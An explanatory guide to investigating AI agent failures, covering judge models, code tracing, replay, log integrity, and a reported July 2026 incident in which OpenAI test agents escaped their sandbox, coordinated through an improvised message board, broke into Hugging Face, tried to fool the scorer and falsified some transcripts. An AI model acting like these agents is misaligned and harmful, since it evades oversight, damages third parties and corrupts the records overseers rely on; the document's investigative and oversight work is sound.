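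A team that wants to use a model as a judge should therefore test it on natural failures from the team's own agents and compare its score with that of simple guesses. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), for example, reports how much a method gains over a guess based only on a step's position.

### Testing a hypothesis across many runs

Some causes, like the length limit in the invoice run, are hard to recognise in a single run but show up as a pattern across many.

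Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system that searches large collections of runs for such patterns. It separates proposing an explanation from testing it:

1. A coordinating agent receives a question, such as why an agent fails at spreadsheet tasks.
2. Agents called scouts read a sample of runs and propose hypotheses. They look for variety and don't try to prove anything.
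3. The coordinator chooses the most promising hypotheses and gives each to an agent called an investigator.
4. The investigator turns the hypothesis into a feature that it can measure in every run. It then compares how common the feature is in successful and failed runs.
5. It labels the hypothesis confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Only confirmed findings go into the report, with their frequency and the runs that support them.

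The coordinator can repeat these steps as often as needed. The agents work mostly by writing Python code, so they don't have to fit thousands of pages of transcripts into their context.

In a typical finding, from a test of difficult academic questions, the agent had used Python for 112 wrong answers, and 94 of these came from code that ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. In 19 runs the agent cross-checked its work but never noticed the mistake, because the checks used the same wrong model.

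To test whether the reports are useful, Manglik and colleagues gave them to professional software engineers who had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet agent. The agent solved 27.0% of new tasks before the changes. Six engineers with reports from Insights Generator raised this to 57.4% on average, while six with reports from a simpler system raised it to 43.2%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but everyone in a group received the same report, so one unusually good or bad report could account for some of the difference.

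On a harder set of professional tasks, the groups reached 20.5% and 18.4%, compared with 19.4% for the unchanged agent. Twelve experts rated individual findings from the two systems without knowing which system had produced them, and the average scores were almost identical. The evidence for the more elaborate system therefore comes largely from the spreadsheet study. Its reports cost about $44 each for the shorter runs and about $174 for the long ones, though a cheaper model reduced the cost for long runs to $19.

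A feature that is common in failed runs may not have caused the failures. For example, failed runs might contain more truncated lists only because difficult requests, which fail more often, also produce longer lists.

### From a step in the log to a line of code

An investigator may know which step went wrong without knowing which part of the program to change. In the GPT-Researcher incident that Cai and colleagues describe, the log pointed to a false document in the program's knowledge base but didn't show which function call had brought the document in.

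Their tool, Origin, connects the steps in a log to the program's source code. The analyst began with 1,895 function calls that could have introduced outside content. Some lines in the log matched log statements in the code, which showed which parts of the program had run. Removing calls on other paths left 1,518. Origin then reduced these to one, as follows:

1. It follows the value returned by each call through the program's variables. This produces a graph of 7,284 points.
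2. The developers label functions that exchange data with the outside world or with the program's own memory. In GPT-Researcher, 41 of 607 functions needed a label, and a language model can suggest them.
3. Origin uses these labels to sort the other functions by purpose, such as retrieving stored information, building prompts or taking actions.
4. The analyst asks for paths on which stored information reaches a prompt and the prompt then influences an action. This leaves 2,213 points.
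5. The analyst inspects the relevant functions in this smaller graph, chooses a likely start and end, and asks for the paths between them. Origin returned four paths, which led to a single call that loads documents from the knowledge base.

The answer identifies the call but not necessarily the false document. The analyst can look up the document if the program logged the call's arguments. Otherwise, the developers know where to add a log statement so that they can trace the next incident to a document.

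Cai and colleagues tried Origin on eight incidents in five applications. In every case, the analyst ended up with only the correct candidate. Five incidents took two queries and three took four. Three existing code-analysis programs were told the correct call and only had to trace its effects, but two of them failed on all eight incidents and the third succeeded on one.

Eight incidents are too few to estimate how often Origin would fail. It also sorted only 70% to 88% of functions correctly, depending on the application. The errors didn't prevent it from finding the right answer in these cases, but a badly sorted function could hide the relevant path in another program.

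Origin's main restriction is that it is designed for fixed workflows, where the source code determines the order of the steps. In an agent such as OpenClaw, the model runs in a loop and decides what to do next while the program runs, so the source code alone can't show which tool brought in the false content. Origin handled one program with such a loop, SWE-agent, because the false content entered before the loop and caused damage after it.

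### Two kinds of replay

With the methods described so far, an investigator can explain a failure without running the agent again. In a replay, the investigator runs the agent again from a recorded state, with either recorded or new responses. What the investigator can learn depends on which responses are used.

A small program can replay **recorded responses** in place of the model and the tools, so that the harness follows its original path. For the invoice run, a developer could feed the stored list of 73 invoices to the harness, pause it after each line of code and see where the list becomes shorter. The replay makes no model calls, and the developer can repeat it as often as necessary.

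Recorded responses can't show whether a repair works. If the developer removes the limit and the harness sends all 73 invoices, the stand-in will still return the old answer of 50,000 euros. A good replay program therefore stops or warns the developer when a new request differs from the recorded one.

An investigator can test a possible cause by restoring the agent to the point just before a suspicious step, changing one thing and letting the model continue with new responses. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs either a test of this kind or a method that such tests have validated. A person or model that only reads the transcript can't tell a cause from something that happened to occur in the same run.

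An investigator can correct an earlier error, insert one, replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length, or attribute the same text to a different source. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

AGDebugger, a research tool for teams of agents, lets a person return to an earlier message, edit it and have the agents continue from there. This is convenient for trying out an idea, but one edited run proves little, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt without the edit. DoVer automates a similar process by editing a plan or message at a saved step and resuming the run.

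Editing the history may not be enough if the error also changed something outside the model. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the deletion from its transcript doesn't bring the file back. The investigator would have to start from a state saved before the deletion, or restore the file as well.

### Checking that the saved state is complete

A saved state can appear complete but omit something important. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and had a fixed program, rather than a model, continue from it.

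The five copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator, so the restored tools failed at different moments than in the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, every copy matched the original.

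Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. Nor would comparing final results, because the program eventually reached the same result every time. An investigator should therefore replay the unchanged run and compare its steps with those of the original before testing any change.

### Measuring where the agent's chances fell

An agent that makes random choices may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next from the same state. We can therefore only give a probability that a correction would have made the run succeed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability by restarting an agent many times from different points in a failed run.

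They write V(t) for the chance of success when the agent continues after step t with its remaining number of steps. The loss at step t is

drop(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t)

Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success. The chance stays at 60% after the first step, falls to 15% after the second and reaches zero after the third. The second step is decisive in the sense that it causes the largest drop, 45 of the 60 percentage points lost. The point of no return is the step after which the chance stays close to zero, which here is the third.

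In the main experiment, a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B attempted 150 programming tasks eight times each. Shen and colleagues chose failed runs from tasks that the agent sometimes solved, rebuilt the state at each step by rerunning the recorded commands, and discarded any run whose output no longer matched the original. They continued the remaining 47 failed runs 15,576 times in total, or about 331 times per run.

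Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, also read each transcript and named the step they judged to be the first mistake. Of the 162 steps they named, only 7 coincided with the biggest drop in the agent's chance of success. Another 43 came after the point of no return. In 107 cases, or 66%, the agent's chance of success didn't fall at the named step. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also named a mistake in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded.

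The models had been asked for the first mistake, so a label wasn't wrong merely because it didn't mark the decisive one. But the labels would have been poor guides to a repair. Restarting the agent at the point Shen and colleagues had measured raised its expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at a model's label lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

In most runs, the researchers had fewer than 32 continuations on at least one side of the biggest drop, so its exact position is uncertain. A serious mistake may also cause no drop. If an agent nearly always misreads a file, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, and the misreading barely lowers it further.

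The invoice run is an extreme case of this. The harness would cut the list every time, so the chance of a correct total is close to zero from the start. Restarting the unchanged agent from each step would give the same near-zero success rate and reveal nothing about the cause, so the investigator has to change the list.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same request often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the token with the highest score.

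Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such operations for each token. Servers usually process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change how the hardware groups the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking. The model then reads the new token as part of its context, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

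Software that always adds numbers in the same order can prevent this, but a customer usually can't control what runs on a provider's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't replay runs exactly on the one hosted model service they tried. An agent's tools can also vary between runs, since a web search or a clock may return something different each time.

As when testing a recorder, an investigator can deal with this by running both versions repeatedly and comparing how often each outcome occurs.

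### Solving the invoice run

The API logs show that the invoice service returned 73 invoices, but the second model request contained only 50. To test whether the missing invoices caused the wrong total, the investigator copies that request and makes a second version with the complete list. The model version, instructions, question and settings stay the same. The investigator sends each version 20 times, in random order, so that any changes on the provider's side affect both versions alike.

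The following counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Answer | 50 invoices | 73 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 euros without a warning | 18 | 0 |
| 50,000 euros with a warning that the list may be incomplete | 2 | 0 |
| 73,000 euros | 0 | 19 |
| Another total | 0 | 1 |

The group with 50 invoices reproduces the original error, so the copied request seems faithful. With all 73 invoices, the model gives the correct total in 19 of 20 calls. The 95% confidence interval for this rate, calculated with the Wilson method that Shen and colleagues also use, is 76% to 99%. For the 50-invoice group, which has no correct totals, it is 0% to 16%.

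Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a result if the list made no difference. There are about 131 billion ways to choose which 19 of the 40 calls have the correct total, and in only 20 of them do all 19 fall in the group with 73 invoices:

20 / 131,282,408,400 ≈ 1 in 6.6 billion

Far fewer calls would be enough to detect an effect this large. If five calls of each kind had all turned out as expected, the probability of getting that result by chance would be 1 in 252.

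The difference shows that the missing 23 invoices caused the wrong total on this request, and that the model can add up the complete list. The logs, not the test, show what removed the invoices, and a replay with recorded responses would identify the line of code.

It is still unclear why the model gave no warning in 18 of the 20 calls, but a third group of calls could test whether putting the count at the top of the list helps. The 20 answers may also be nearly identical because the temperature was zero, so they are weak evidence of how the model would treat a different list. The investigator could test that by varying the amounts and order of the invoices.

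The developers can raise the limit or have the harness fetch long lists in parts. They should then rerun the whole request, because the test covered only the second model call and a longer list might exceed another limit.

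## Reconstructing an incident from several parties' records

In the invoice run, one company operates the agent and can collect every record it needs. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, each company has only part of the evidence, and the agent may have changed some of it. Before combining the records, an investigator has to decide how much to trust each one.

### What makes a record usable as evidence

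A log is easier to trust if its entries are numbered consecutively, because the numbers help a reader notice gaps. If entry 412 follows entry 409, two entries are missing, but without numbers the log would look complete.

Clocks matter as soon as the records come from more than one machine. A difference of two seconds can make a file appear to change before the agent's command to change it. Computers can synchronise their clocks over the network, but an investigator can't assume that they did. If both machines logged the same request and response, the investigator can estimate the difference afterwards:

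offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

Suppose the harness sends a request at t1 = 0.0 seconds and receives the response at t4 = 0.6 seconds by its own clock. The invoice service receives the request at t2 = 2.3 seconds and responds at t3 = 2.7 seconds by its clock. The service's clock is ahead by an estimated ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2 = (2.3 + 2.1) / 2 = 2.2 seconds. The two messages spent a total of 0.2 seconds on the network, so the estimate is wrong by at most 0.1 seconds.

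The log should also be out of the agent's reach, ideally on a separate machine that allows new entries but not changes or deletions. The agent must not have credentials for that machine or any way to obtain them.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value, and each entry's hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), entry(n))

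Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy function is enough to show the principle. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the entry and keeps the remainder after division by 997. The chain starts at 1. Suppose someone changes 73 to 50 in the first entry to blame the invoice service.

| Entry | Stored hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returned 73 invoices | 104 | 81 |
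| The model received 50 invoices | 283 | 567 |
| The model answered 50,000 euros | 947 | 778 |

The stored hash of the first entry no longer fits. If the forger replaces it with 81, the second entry no longer fits, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, so the operator should regularly send the latest one to another organisation. A copy of 947 kept elsewhere would contradict the forger's 778. It would also reveal that someone had deleted the last entries, which otherwise leaves a valid chain. (With the toy function, anyone could find a different entry that gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

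A hash chain protects an entry only after it is recorded. If a tool's result was already false when the harness received it, the chain preserves the false result.

Investigators also need a record of custody showing who copied each file, when, from which machine, and who has had access since. They should hash each copy immediately and work on a duplicate. Otherwise, another party can argue that the evidence changed after collection.

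### The information an investigator needs

Even a well-protected log may leave out the relevant facts. Ezell and colleagues worked out what an investigator needs by asking what can cause an incident. They distinguish three types of factor:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent, for example its training data.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation, for example a malicious instruction on a web page.
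- **Cognitive factors** are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

To find out which factors contributed to the incident, they recommend collecting activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The activity logs should include the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning text and its browser history.

In the invoice run, the harness's documentation might mention the 10,000-byte limit, and information about the tool would show whether it can report the total number of invoices.

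### How long companies have to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires some logging, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The provider must also keep the technical documentation for ten years.

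These duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

The Act describes the purpose of the logs only in general terms, so a company could probably comply without storing the full context of every model call, which investigators often need most. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system's release, so even without the delay it would probably not have covered the agents in the next case.

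### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to have no direct internet access. Agents got past the safeguards, exchanged messages with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Evidence of the attack ended up in at least five places:

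- **OpenAI's transcripts** contained each agent's actions and raw reasoning text.
- **Artifactory**, an internal server that supplied the agents with software packages, contained their messages, because they used it as an improvised message board.
- **A third-party sandbox**, rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, contained logs of commands that agents ran from there.
- **Hugging Face's platform logs** recorded activity on its own machines.
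- **Public repositories and accounts** contained files that the agents had stored there.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face noticed the break-in when several signals together pointed to an intrusion in a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model had powered it.

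While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the third-party sandbox. On 27 July it published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the timeline's summary of the method. The investigators extracted commands and test submissions from the recovered logs and used a language model to decipher most of the data the agents had encrypted. They then matched these actions with logs from Hugging Face's servers and API.

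Combining the sandbox and platform logs is better than using either alone, because the sandbox logs show what the agents tried to do and the platform logs help show which attempts took effect. The distinction mattered because most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports.

The result was a timeline of 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That averages about one action every 22 seconds. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily counts, which peak at 7,677 on 11 July, the day the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The total includes only actions the company could recover, so the true number may be higher.

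Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. Its investigators first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. This also helped with custody, because the logs and the credentials in them never left the company.

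Outsiders also hold some of the evidence. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that a security company's monitoring system had automatically catalogued 544 objects from two public repositories the agents used for storage, and had retrieved 510 of them. The uploads cover less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controlled these copies, so they provide an independent check on both companies' accounts for that period.

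### Why OpenAI found the connection only on 20 July

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. One came around 26 May, when an internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

| Date | What OpenAI learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
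| 5 July | Artifactory had failed, and someone had gained administrator access to it | Took it offline, saved its storage, fixed known weaknesses and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test |
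| 20 July | The agents' stored files contained Hugging Face credentials | Contacted Hugging Face and compared findings |

The alert on 27 June was a chance to stop the agents two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The two companies could not have connected their records before 11 July, when the breach began.

The delay occurred partly because information didn't reach the right people. The responders in June knew about the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know in early July that it existed or recognize the importance of the agents' communication. The staff who investigated the failed server therefore dealt with a compromised Artifactory, and the company restarted the tests after repairing it.

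Another reason was that too few of the most informative records were checked. OpenAI already had programs that checked agents' reasoning text for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mainly for internal coding work and less for research runs. It claims its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made this estimate after the event, and its report doesn't give the number of false alarms the monitoring produces.

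Shared credentials may also have made the records harder to use. Before the July repairs, many research runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credentials. A server log that records only the login can't show which of thousands of agents made a request.

Finally, neither company had the other's records. OpenAI had transcripts of the attack but didn't know that they described the break-in Hugging Face had announced. Hugging Face had logs of the break-in but didn't know whose agents were responsible. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, but only about OpenAI's data.

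OpenAI and Hugging Face finally connected their investigations when OpenAI reported the credentials it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

This match alone would not have been proof, because the agents had found some of the Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, where other attackers could have found them too. The connection became much more certain when Hugging Face reported that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and an outside account the agents had used for storage. Neither company has made clear when Hugging Face first noticed that address. If it was before 17 July, a more specific conversation that day might have settled the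 question three days earlier.

Companies could make such comparisons without revealing their credentials. Each would hash the credentials in its evidence, and the two would then compare hashes, which would match only for credentials that both had found.

Once OpenAI knew where to look, it could trace the agents' activity much further back. The earliest file an agent wrote to the server dated from 20 April, exactly three months before the connection. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the records of this early activity.

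### METR and Redwood Research's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did this in six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

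One of the two main sources was a copy of the message board. The relevant part of Artifactory contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million had names beginning with a prefix that the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. After reassembly, they amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files.

The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning text. The researchers traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, which let the researchers follow a plan from one agent to another. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

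The choice of transcripts affected what the researchers could learn. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how the attack happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents joined it. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for the message board. The researchers also learned from this larger set that "PHASEONE" was part of an agent's name, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as they had thought.

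Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search and summarise the material, then checked selected passages themselves.

### Limits of the investigation

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated when each action occurred and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI had retrieved for 20 tool calls.

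To test for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts were incomplete, partly because the agents' machines had been reset, and they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, these figures could be off by a few percentage points.

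Agents could have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained administrator access to the system running Artifactory by 19 July. The researchers saw agents try to do this but never succeed. They had no transcripts from 19 July, but they think it unlikely that agents changed the board substantially. Agents also communicated through other channels, though these probably carried only a small share of the messages.

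Relying on AI agents for the analysis caused further problems because, according to the researchers, the agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only some of them. Such errors aren't surprising, since automated tools also often name the wrong step in a failed run.

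The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarised a malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was either. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. A second analysis by a model from a different developer would have reduced this risk.

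OpenAI influenced the report's scope and contents. It and the researchers agreed on seven questions for the report to address, which excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also acknowledge that their wish to encourage other companies to invite investigators influenced some decisions about the text.

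### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they can't rule out more careful falsification, which would be harder to detect.

An investigator should therefore check important steps in a transcript against records the agent couldn't change, such as operating-system events or packet captures from a recorder outside its control. For actions against another company, that company's logs are the best check. If a transcript and Hugging Face's server logs both show a request at the same time, an agent would have had to falsify both records to mislead an investigator.

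OpenAI's report seems to contradict this finding. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but claims that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two reports may describe different runs. Or OpenAI may mean only that no agent changed a log after the harness had written it, in which case the harness could still have recorded false results. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and neither report explains the difference.

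### Comparing the three accounts

| Account | Main records | Can establish best | Has little or no evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its platform logs and recovered sandbox logs | What the agents did to its systems and data | The agents' reasoning and earlier events at OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Transcripts, Artifactory's storage, security alerts and training records | How the behaviour developed and when staff received warnings | Activity inside Hugging Face that left no trace in its own records |
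| METR and Redwood Research | The message board and about 1,300 transcripts | How the agents cooperated and what reasons they gave | Training, OpenAI's response and events after 13 July |

The accounts agree on the main course of events, and some of this agreement comes from separate records. Hugging Face's count of actions and the number of messages on OpenAI's server both peak on 11 July. The two counts aren't comparable in size, because an agent could carry out many actions without writing a message.

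The accounts differ on the agents' motive. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's description is similar. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many of the agents were already convinced their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents' commands fit both explanations, since an agent with either motive would download private files about the test. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning and messages, so their account of the motive is better supported. Reasoning text can omit what influenced a model, but in the messages the agents asked other agents to do specific work, much of it to fool the scorer.

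The two companies' timelines also differ. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that Hugging Face's first recovered command with full administrator rights on an outside sandbox dates from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table of events puts the first execution of code in the Modal sandbox at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. If both accounts refer to the same sandbox, as seems likely, OpenAI may have lacked a record of the earlier commands or required stronger evidence before counting an event as confirmed. Investigators could resolve this by comparing the original log entries, which neither company has published in full.

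The accounts also differ on how many of the test's tasks were impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30% to 40% from the test's creators. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Both figures can be right if models solved some "impossible" tasks by using a different flaw from the intended one.

Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that impossible tasks drew agents to it. But OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. Agents probably spend more effort on tasks they can't solve, so the figures don't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of longer reasoning.

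All three types of factor described by Ezell and colleagues seem to have contributed to the incident, and identifying each one required different records. OpenAI's training records showed a system factor, which was that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for using unauthorised channels. The impossible tasks and the messages from other agents were contextual factors. The reasoning text showed a cognitive factor, the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had solved a task.

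In September, a group of outside researchers added a fourth account based entirely on public traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes behaviour missing from earlier accounts, including the agents ignoring a warning from Hugging Face. The group also published its dataset so others can check its conclusions.

### Access for future investigations

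Wijk and colleagues want developers to bring in independent researchers early. Their own experience supports this, because each return visit gave them more data and led to substantial changes in their report. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the company to select and supply the data.

In July, METR had published a proposal for what an independent investigation should examine after such an incident. OpenAI's agreement with the researchers left out three of the proposal's questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how their behaviour arose in training. Investigators would need transcripts from unrelated runs, training records and the ability to test the model to answer these questions.

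Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the internal research model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and told them its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable way to contain the model, but it meant nobody could restart a run with, for example, a solvable task and check whether the agent still joined the attack.

OpenAI ran one experiment of this kind, using a test it built to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions of a released product, which suggests that the lightweight test setup contributed a great deal to the behaviour. The results are preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. Outside investigators could repeat the experiment if OpenAI let them run the original model on an isolated machine.
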